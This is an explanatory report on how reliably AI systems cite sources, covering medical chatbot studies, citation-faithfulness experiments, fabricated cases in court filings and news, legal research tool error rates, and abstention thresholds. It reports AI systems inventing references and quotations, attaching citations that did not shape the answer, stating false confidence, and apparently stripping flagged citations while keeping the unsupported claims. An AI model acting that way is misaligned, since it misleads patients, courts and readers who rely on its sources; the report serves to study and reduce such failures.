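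The chatbots declined only two of the 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*. Those subjects suggest that Meta AI refused because of a policy more than a lack of knowledge, but they don't prove it. Chatbots that failed to find complete references almost always answered anyway.

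Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the researchers had used an adversarial framework to put the models under strain, so the 49.6% is not an estimate of how often chatbots mislead ordinary users. The companies have also replaced their February 2025 models several times.

### Real pages that do not support the claim

A model with web search can cite real pages that do not support its claims. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated test for this called SourceCheckup. GPT-4 wrote one question from each of 1,200 web pages, drawn equally from the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors), and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Five models answered the questions and cited sources. Software downloaded the sources, and GPT-4 split the answers into statements and compared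 each statement with every source in the same answer.

A statement counted as supported if at least one source cited anywhere in the answer backed it. This is more lenient than citation recall, because the source can be attached to a different claim. In the worked example above, the 7.5 ml would probably count as supported, since the children's label is cited elsewhere in the answer.

Only 40% to 70% of the links from models without web access led to a working page. GPT-4 with web search did not have that problem, but its sources failed to support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The later version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 statement-source pairs. GPT-4o with web search had about the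 same two failure rates. Across all seven models, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported.

The two rates for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers. In a sample that a doctor checked for the 2024 version, answers averaged between four and five statements. If each statement had an independent 70% chance of support, only about a fifth of answers would be fully supported (0.7⁴·⁶ ≈ 0.19), but slightly more than half were. Some questions probably lead to pages that support nearly everything in the answer, while others lead to pages that support little.

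GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the models under test. To check its judgments, three doctors assessed 284 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority view 88% of the time. That was higher than the average agreement between individual doctors, so the broad result is credible, but a difference of a few points between two models would mean little.

### Sources that did not shape the answer

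Comparing a claim with its source cannot show whether the model used the source, so researchers change the documents and see whether the citation moves. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model received five Wikipedia passages with each question and marked which passage each phrase of its answer came from. The researchers then copied one of the cited phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked again. The added phrase gave no fact about penguins, so if the model cites what it uses, its citation should not have moved to that passage.

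Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked that passage at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. The paper's abstract concludes that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. But that figure is the rate at which one model followed a planted phrase in the condition where it did so most often, not the share of its ordinary citations that it attached after the fact.

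Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of the answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still there.

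They also added a control, subtracting how often the model would cite the same passage without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted).

For passages that the model has already cited for another sentence, the raw citation rate is misleading without the control. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the model cited these passages 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them. The control rate was 100% because the researchers had chosen the passages for having been cited. For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero, so the raw rate needs no adjustment. It was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and 2.9% on a set that used other web pages.

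Part of the gap between 57% and 14% comes from which cases were counted. Wallat and colleagues seem to have counted only those in which the copied phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. Counting every case would lower their figure from 57% to between 36% and 40%. The rest of the gap may reflect differences in models, prompts or phrase length.

Both results depend on a debatable reading of the test. The altered passage contains the planted words of the claim, so a model that cites it could be following an instruction to cite where the words appear. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applied. The test also doesn't prove that the original citation was attached afterwards, but it does show that a few matching words can move a citation. This is worrying for doses, because a leaflet might contain "180 mg" for a different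 reason.

Training search agents to answer correctly did not make their citations measurably more resistant to planted words. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards based mainly on whether the final answer was right. None followed the planted words significantly less often than the original model, and one, R-Search, was 3 points worse on the web pages. The test would probably have detected a change of about 7 points, so a smaller improvement is still possible. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, although they could search for more during training.

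*How Do LLMs Cite?* looks inside a model for the cause. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that answered the question and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied the results of intermediate calculations from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how strongly the model preferred to open a citation bracket over ending the sentence. If d is that preference, the effect of a patch is

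score = (d_patched − d_irrelevant) / (d_relevant − d_irrelevant).

A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the tendency to cite, and 0 means it had no effect. If d is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after the patch, the score is 3/6 = 0.5.

The early layers of the model appeared to mark a name that occurs in both the document and the question, such as "Uganda". Many components in the middle layers passed this signal on, and late layers turned it into a decision to cite. The model's internal state when it produced the answer was not among the strongest influences on that decision. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may run partly in parallel with answering and may rely on shortcuts such as matching names.

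If other models work the same way, the adult label is the kind of source they would wrongly cite, because it contains the name of the medicine in the question. But the main experiment used one small model, one document at a time and questions with a single short answer, so its finding is only a plausible explanation for mistakes in commercial products.

An operator can run a simpler test on a dosing system by changing 15 mg per kilogram to 12 in a test copy of the children's label, then asking for the dose for a 12 kg child. If the answer changes from 180 to 144 mg, the label influenced it. If it stays at 180, the model is answering from memory, whatever it cites. The test is based on one of Wallat and colleagues' conditions for faithful citation, that changing the relevant information should change the answer or how the model reaches it. In source binding, software copies the values from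 a record, so each figure is linked to its source by design.

In a study mostly about how brands appear in AI answers, Zhen and colleagues found that nearly 40% of the sources listed by four Chinese platforms (Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen) never appeared in the body of the answer. A long list of references can therefore make an answer look better researched than it is.

### Poor sources and distorted ones

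Whether a source is good depends on the question. A personal blog may be fine for a recipe but not for a child's dose of medicine. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured both whether cited sources suited the question and whether they supported the claims they were cited for. It used 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, which are question-and-answer sites on subjects from programming to medicine and law. Ten models with web search, from five companies, answered every question. The researchers evaluated the 761,495 citations whose pages they could download.

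They scored each citation from 1 to 5 on three scales, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

- Fidelity is how accurately the sentence reflects the page, including whether it drops a qualification or reverses the meaning. 30.6% of citations failed.
- Suitability is whether that type of source is credible enough for the subject. 27.1% failed.
- Alignment is whether the page's purpose fits the user's, which it would not if a promotional page answered a factual question. 5.1% failed.

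Over 44% of citations failed on at least one scale, but only 0.42% failed on all three, which is the rate expected if the three kinds of failure were independent (0.306 × 0.271 × 0.051 ≈ 0.0042). A company that tested only whether its sources support its answers would therefore miss most of the unsuitable sources.

Models that did well on one scale often did badly on another. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official sources and failed on suitability only 8.0% of the time, but it failed on fidelity for 42.3% of its citations. Claude Haiku failed on fidelity only 12.3% of the time but failed on suitability 30.1% of the time, partly because it took almost a third of its citations from blogs and social media. For most models, suitability failures were nearly twice as common on high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance as on other subjects.

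Seo and colleagues attribute 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality to differences between providers. They suspect that these differences come from the search systems that supply sources to the models, since models from the same company cited similar types of source. If so, changing the search system may improve suitability more than changing the model. But they could not separate the effect of a company's search system from the effects of everything else its models have in common.

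The fidelity figures also need some caution. A small model, GPT-4o mini, made all the judgements, although it agreed well with human annotators on samples of 200. The researchers could download only 58.3% of the distinct pages, and a page that loaded incompletely could make an accurate sentence look invented. They argue that the true failure rates are higher, because forums, which are often poor sources, blocked their downloads more than other sites did, but this argument is stronger for suitability than for fidelity.

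The paper's figures for how many people are affected do not agree either. According to the abstract, up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation, but the introduction puts the figure at up to 90%. Both figures are shares of a model's answers, not results from a study of users. With almost seven evaluated citations per answer, a high share is unsurprising, and some of the misleading citations will concern trivial details.

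### Better answers or only easier checking

Requiring a citation for every claim might make a model rely more on documents and less on memory, or drop claims it can't source. It might also just add links to the same claims. To find out, researchers would have to give the same model the same questions and documents with and without the requirement and compare how many answers were right, which none of the experiments above did.

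Some indirect evidence suggests that citing and answering can improve together. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components of Llama involved in citing, its share of correct answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, rose from 55% to 64%. But the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%. The intervention may have made the model attend more to the documents in general, which is different from asking it for citations.

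However, giving GPT-4o and Llama medical passages to cite did not make their answers more factual in an experiment by Kim and colleagues. Giving more citations also doesn't make each one more reliable. GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 links per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7, but Rao and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's links failed twice as often. Seo and colleagues found that answers with more citations had fewer fidelity failures (28% versus 35%) but more unsuitable sources (31% versus 22%).

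A citation rule can add errors if the model has no documents to cite. An invented reference is a false claim, and it makes the sentence beside it seem better supported. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports that three of four models produced no citations even when asked for them, and some stated that they could not. If a model has no access to the literature, saying that it cannot provide citations is better than listing plausible titles.

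The rule is more useful when software enforces it, for example by passing each claim and its cited source to an entailment verifier and deleting the claims that fail. In the worked example, this would delete the statement the parent needs most, that a 12 kg child needs 7.5 ml, even though it is true. The operator would do better to send that claim back for a new citation. Citations also save the verifier from searching for evidence itself, so the rule makes checking easier even where it doesn't directly improve accuracy.

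The instructions can also let the model decline to answer. Khan and Bhuyan told their models to answer only from the numbered passages, cite one passage per sentence, and reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. The models declined to answer 15% to 52% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset. Some of these replies probably prevented a guess, but others may have withheld answers that the passages contained. The experiment did not measure how many were of each kind.

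### Whether readers open the sources

If citations mainly make checking easier, their value depends on whether users check. Seo and colleagues write that users rarely verify the pages behind a citation, but they base this on earlier work and did not observe users.

Interviews with doctors give a more favourable picture. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians in the United States and the Netherlands described checking a model's references and feeling reassured by them. One said they used the search service Perplexity because it shows its sources. But people tend to overstate their good habits in interviews, and interviews don't measure how often doctors open a link in a busy surgery.

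Looking at which sources a model used is also a limited check, because it can show whether they are reputable but not whether they support the claim. A doctor who saw the manufacturer's adult label in the list of sources would have good reason to trust it, but could miss that it contains no dose for a child.

Checking properly takes time. In the study of systematic reviews, researchers spent 10 to 60 minutes per review evaluating and fact-checking the models' answers. Gemini's deep research agent averaged 113 links per question, so a reader spending one minute on each link would need almost two hours. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that members of the public may lack the time, database access, language or medical knowledge to check at all, and that they face the task only after they have a convenient answer.

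Citations to parts of sentences, mentioned above under source binding, reduce this work. A designer can reduce it further by showing the cited line beside the dose, so that a parent doesn't have to open the leaflet.

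## Invented and misused sources in law and news

Lawyers are supposed to read every case they cite in a brief, the written argument that a party files with a court. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look up those cases too, so invented sources are often discovered, and judges write public decisions about them. Journalists also depend on sources, but many of theirs are interviews and remarks that nobody else can look up.

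### Court decisions on invented sources

The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research. Their brief cited seven cases that did not exist, according to *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a later US appeal court decision. When the court challenged them, they handed in copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion, as Charlotin records in *AI Hallucination Cases*.

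Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains this database of court decisions from around the world. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that somebody relied on material invented by AI, and some in which the AI use was unconfirmed. He had identified 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026. The first 54 days of the fourth quarter added 117, a pace that would bring that quarter's total to about 200.

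Some of this fall may not be real, because Charlotin needs time to find new decisions and will probably add more for recent months. He attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools, though the evidence for that is mixed. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* describes an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which new models almost never made up academic sources. But *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre CITP, reports that legal hallucination rates have not fallen consistently from one GPT model to the next.

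People also disagree about how serious the problem is. The judges in *Fletcher* wrote in February 2026 that it was getting worse, while Charlotin told Robert that there were not that many cases, all things considered. The database cannot settle this because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, or how many invented sources went unnoticed.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries in the database in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Only 158 of the 587 recorded a sum above $1. The median of those sums was $3,000, and they include the other side's legal fees as well as fines.

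Government lawyers and judges have produced documents with similar faults. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court confirmed that a government lawyer's response contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented earlier court decisions. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi whose temporary order cited a nonexistent decision, misquoted the legislation at issue and relied on statements from fictitious people. A law clerk had used AI to help draft the order. In October 2026 an appeals court moved the case to a different judge.

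### What courts require of lawyers

Most US courts have not needed a new rule, because existing ones already make the lawyer who signs a document responsible for its accuracy. The court that decided *Fletcher* considered making lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the proposal after several commenters argued that existing duties were enough. Florida's rules are more explicit and require filings to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

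A lawyer cannot meet this duty by having another AI system check the citations. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. After he filed two more documents with false citations, the judge entered judgment against his client without a trial, and in October 2026 she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She held that submitting cases he had not read would by itself have broken the rules, and she did not object to his use of AI.

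Courts also expect lawyers to admit errors quickly. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases and did not mention AI. The court fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Vaquill quotes a June 2026 decision, *Lnu v. Blanche*, in which another appeal court instructed lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and their opponents immediately and disclose the error's source. The court suspended the lawyers in that case from practising before it for six months.

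The duty covers facts as well as law. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 and held him in contempt over his brief in a murder appeal, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*. He had given ChatGPT a transcript and other case materials and asked for a summary. The summary it produced included testimony from witnesses who did not exist.

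In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council has recommended that witnesses in civil cases declare that AI did not generate or influence the essential information in their statements. *Inteligența artificială a inventat legi și declarații folosite în instanță*, a Romanian news report, says investigative journalists found at least 25 cases in Romania in 2026 in which someone misused AI.

### Error rates of legal research tools

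Many of the lawyers in these cases used a general chatbot, but legal publishers sell tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, described earlier, to search the publishers' own databases of cases before answering. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test so that they could not later select the ones that made the tools look bad.

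- 80 were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams.
- 70 depended on the place or date, such as questions about overturned cases or about points on which US appeal courts disagree.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 contained a false premise that the tool should have corrected.

Legal experts graded each answer by hand. They first decided whether it was correct, and a single false statement made the whole answer incorrect. If it was correct, they checked its citations. For example, an answer saying that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage would be accurate if it cited *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established this right. If it instead cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, it would count as a hallucination because it falsely presents *Miranda* as support. The researchers classed an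 answer with no citation as incomplete, along with refusals. A fourth person independently graded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, answering without any documents, hallucinated more often than all three, so retrieval probably helped. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low largely because of the questions it did not properly answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about 46% of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis.

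Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis, which gave them more chances to contain an error. If errors were independent and equally common in every stretch of text, lengthening the Lexis answers to 350 words would raise their rate to

1 − 0.83^(350/219) ≈ 26%.

On this rough estimate, length explains about half the gap between the two tools.

The vendors' main defence is a narrow definition of hallucination. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and later said it was promising real linked citations, not perfect answers. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the other two tools, seemed to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. By that definition the tools did much better, since most of their links led to real documents. But Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet it by linking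 to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, in answer to every question. A lawyer needs a case that supports the argument, so their broader definition is more useful.

Thomson Reuters also refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool, and the researchers could add it only after publishing their first results. Those results covered the company's Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on articles by its own lawyers rather than the full body of case law. This narrower source helps explain why the tool left so many questions unanswered, and makes it a poor guide to what Thomson Reuters could offer.

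The grading was strict and the questions were deliberately varied, so a lawyer with routine questions might have seen fewer errors. All three products may also have improved since 2024. Recent court decisions show that such tools still produce errors, but not how often. Vaquill found that 30 to 40 of the US entries involving lawyers named a product sold to lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 case, the lawyer admitted using Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel.

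### A real case cited for the wrong point

Software can check most of a legal citation without understanding any law. The reference for *Mata v. Avianca* is 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, which means page 443 of volume 678 in a published series of federal decisions. An automatic check could work as follows.

1. Look up the volume and page. If no decision starts there, the case may be invented.
2. Compare the names. One of the invented cases in *Mata*, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, would have failed here, because its reference led to a different case.
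3. Search the decision for any words the brief puts in quotation marks.
4. Decide whether the court held what the brief claims it held.

The first three steps compare numbers and words. In *Fletcher*, the court listed 16 fabricated quotations, 15 of them attributed to earlier decisions, and a text search should have flagged those 15. But the brief also claimed that an earlier court had reversed a penalty when it had affirmed it. The case and the reference were real, so only someone who read the decision could have found the error.

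The fourth step is difficult because a judgment contains many statements that the court does not endorse. These include the losing side's arguments, the ruling under appeal and older rules that the court may overturn. Magesh and colleagues found errors of all these types. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised users' full ownership of what they created in the game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the game's owner. Lexis cited *People v. Lopez* in support of a rule on searching cars that *Lopez* had overturned. A verifier given only the passage describing the old rule would find that the passage matched the claim.

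Removing a bad citation can hide an error if the claim it supported stays in the text. Westlaw's database puts a red flag on decisions that are no longer good law. Its AI tool sometimes stated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case, and Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software was removing flagged citations after the model had written its answer. According to Vaquill, lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that the cases were supposed to support, and the court called this a cover-up. When a citation fails a check, the claim that depended on it should be removed too, unless another source supports it.

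Invented cases still make up most of the recorded errors. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports a commercial analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. These figures include only errors that somebody noticed. The true share of misused cases is probably higher, because one search can expose an invented case, while finding a misused one may take an hour's reading. *Fletcher* notes that false quotations and false statements of law attributed to real cases are now a common form of the problem.

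### AI assistants and the news

The largest test of AI assistants on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was the most common fault. 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major inaccuracies.

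Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. The broadcasters have a stake in how AI companies use their work, and the companies have since replaced the models tested. But journalists were well placed to judge whether an answer misreported their own outlet's stories.

News organisations have also published invented material. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that a publication dismissed a reporter who covered AI after he used quotations that AI had made up. Willison (2026) reproduces a correction from The New York Times, which had printed an AI summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as if it were his own words. As with a false quotation from a real case, the source exists, and the remark may fit his opinions. Techdirt describes a website that,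 within two months, quoted at least five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The group could tell that they were invented because it knows who works there, but an ordinary reader could not.

### Where a register makes checking possible

Courts number and publish their decisions, and several large databases hold them, so software can search an authoritative register. News has no equivalent register of what people say. An outlet's archive can confirm that it published an article, and a recording can confirm a quotation, but a remark that appears in no archive may still be genuine.

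This difference determines what a failed search means. Suppose that 1 in 100 sources is invented, that invented sources never appear in the register, and that the register contains a share c of the real ones. The chance that a missing source is invented is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − c)).

If the register holds 99.9% of real sources, a citation missing from it has about a 91% chance of being invented, and software could reasonably block the citation until somebody checks it. If the register holds only half, the chance is about 2%, and nearly every alarm would be false.

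Scientific citations fall somewhere between those in law and news in how easily they can be checked, since many articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier that software can look up. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) describes how software checked 21.6 million references with DOIs by comparing each cited title with the registered one. It flagged 1,135, or about 1 in 19,000. Two experts reviewed 400 of these and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious, so even with a good register, a person should check a flagged reference before accusing an author.

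That method covers only references with a DOI, and a model may invent a title without one. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references of all kinds and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 alone were invented. Even as a share of all 111 million, that is about 1 in 755, or 25 times the rate in the DOI check. The two collections cover different subjects and years, but references without a DOI may account for much of the difference.

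Legal databases can also contain false citations, because when a judge cites an invented case in a real ruling, the ruling enters the databases with that citation in it. UNC Law Library describes how database publishers have had to decide how to display such cases. A checker should look for the decision itself, because a mention in another judgment does not prove that it exists.

In news, the safer approach is to include a quotation only if software can find it in an identified recording, transcript or article, as in source binding. This would exclude some genuine remarks, but the system would not have to treat a failed search as proof that the person never said it.

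## How a system decides not to answer

Leaving out a quotation that software cannot find in the source is a simple case of abstention, because the search either succeeds or fails. For most questions, a system has an answer that is probably right, and it has to decide whether the probability is high enough to give that answer. That depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with the benefit of a right one.

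### The threshold formula

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0, and an error loses L points. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which rearranges to

p > L/(1 + L).

Suppose a system is 95% sure of a dose. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the threshold is 9/10 = 0.90 and the system answers, with an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50. If a wrong answer loses 99 points, the threshold is 0.99 and the system abstains, because the expected score for answering would be 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4.

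OpenAI instead chooses a confidence threshold t first and sets the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. (Its paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and any guess is worth making.

Chow (1957) derived the rule for machines that read printed characters and could reject the ones they were unsure of. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the usual form, in which a system rejects a case when the expected loss from its best prediction exceeds the loss from rejecting. The two forms agree because, compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + L. The system therefore abstains when its chance of error is above 1/(1 + L), which is a tenth when L = 9.

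Some operators can't put a number on L. A clinic might know only that its pharmacist can take 50 of the day's 1,000 questions. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) notes that Chow solved this version too. The system should send the pharmacist the 50 questions whose answers it is least sure of. Another clinic might insist that at most 1% of the system's answers be wrong and want as many questions answered as that limit allows. Franc and colleagues proved that all these aims lead to the same strategy, which is to abstain when the expected cost of answering is above a cut-off. Only the cut-off's value differs.

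*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system only has to determine whether the probability that an answer is correct is above the threshold, not estimate it exactly. If the threshold is 0.90 and the true probability is 0.95, an estimate of 0.99 doesn't change the decision, but if the true probability is 0.85, an estimate of 0.95 releases an answer that the system should have withheld.

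A single penalty L also counts all wrong doses equally, although answering 200 mg when the correct dose is 180 mg is a much smaller mistake than answering 1,800 mg. The general form of the rule allows a separate penalty for each kind of error. Suppose an answer has a 95% chance of being right, a 4% chance of being slightly wrong, which loses 2 points, and a 1% chance of being ten times too high, which loses 200. The expected score is 0.95 − 0.08 − 2.00 = −1.13, so the system should abstain, whereas it would have answered with a flat penalty of 9.

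### Reasons for abstaining

The probability of a right answer can be low for several reasons, and they call for different replies. (A policy refusal is separate, since no value of p would lift it.)

| Reason | Example | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not know | A medicine that its training data hardly mentioned | Look it up, or say so and suggest a pharmacist |
| The question lacks a fact | No weight for the child | Ask for the weight |
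| The sources are silent | The label has no dose for newborns | Say that the label gives none, and refer the parent to a doctor |
| The sources conflict | The label and a hospital guideline differ | Show both, with their dates |
| No answer exists | The dose on next year's label | Explain why nobody can know yet |

A clarifying question is worth asking when the user has the missing fact and that fact would change the answer. Suppose a system that assumes a child's weight has a 30% chance of giving the right dose. Under the threshold formula with L = 9, answering scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 on average, and abstaining scores 0. If the system asks the parent for the weight and is then 99% sure of the dose, its expected score is 0.99 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.90, minus a deduction for the parent's time. Asking for the child's name would take the same time without improving the answer.

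A partial answer also helps when a fact is missing. "15 mg per kilogram" is true for any child the label covers, and a parent who knows the weight can calculate the dose, though they might make a mistake. The system can instead state its assumption, as in "180 mg, if your child weighs 12 kg". Models seldom do this unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) removed a key detail from factual questions. Five models asked for the detail about a third of the time, and only 5.7% of their attempted answers stated an assumption or noted the gap.

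The system can also give a partial answer when sources conflict. If the label lists 15 mg per kilogram and the guideline lists 12, the system can report that both are below 20, which may be all a parent who has already given a dose needs to know. If the model lacks the knowledge, asking the parent questions will not help.

### What a confidence signal has to do

A system has to estimate p from signals, and a good signal has both calibration and discrimination. With good calibration, about 90% of the answers given 90% confidence are right. OpenAI compares this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, which AUROC measures. A signal can have one without the other. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated,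 but its confidence scores don't help find the errors.

Later training can worsen calibration. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

Calibration is also the easier property to repair. Terven and colleagues used a signal called P(True), for which the software shows a model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. If z is the model's raw score for "True" minus its raw score for "False", and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability, the two versions of the signal are

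uncorrected confidence = σ(z)

corrected confidence = σ(αz + β).

The researchers chose α and β to fit the results on 500 questions with known answers. On trivia questions, this lowered the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), from 0.314 to 0.189. AUROC stayed at 0.779 because the correction stretched and shifted the scores without changing their order.

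### Signals from one answer

The cheapest signal is the probability the model gave to each token, a word or piece of a word, as it wrote the answer. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, but that punishes length. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each come to 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. Researchers often take the geometric mean instead, which is 0.95 for the same answer. But an average can hide one doubtful figure. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the one containing the dose has 0.50, the mean is

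(0.99¹⁹ × 0.50)^(1/20) ≈ 0.96,

although the dose is a coin flip. A dosing system should therefore look at the tokens in the number itself.

Wording also distorts token probabilities. A model might give "180 mg" a probability of 0.5 and "180 milligrams" 0.4, so neither answer looks safe even though the dose itself has a probability of 0.9. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on prompting models to abstain, lists wording, length and relevance among the things that distort these scores. Token probabilities need no extra computing, but the provider has to release them, and the service that Sadi and colleagues used returned empty probability fields on every call.

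Anyone can ask a model to state its confidence as a number, which adds only a few words to the output. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced this number to a signal that forms while the model is answering. The signal carried information beyond the token probabilities, which gives some reason to take the number seriously.

The confidence a model states is often too high, however. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models also tend to repeat a few round numbers, which leaves an operator with few places to set a threshold. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) tests a remedy that averages all the numbers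 the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "90" a probability of 0.6 and "50" a probability of 0.4, its confidence is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%. With Qwen3-32B, this method's AUROC was 0.9 points higher than that of ordinary stated confidence and 4.7 points higher than that of token probabilities. The method needs access to token probabilities, which not every commercial model provides.

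Ordinary users see neither number, only whether the model writes "I think" or "might", which is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In the tests by Sadi and colleagues, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56, barely better than chance. The models were no more likely to hedge a wrong answer when the question lacked a key detail.

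### Agreement between several answers

A model's output usually varies when it is asked the same question repeatedly, so software can ask ten times and count how many answers match. If eight answers are 180 mg, one is 120 mg and one is 1,800 mg, agreement is 80%. This works with any model, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one.

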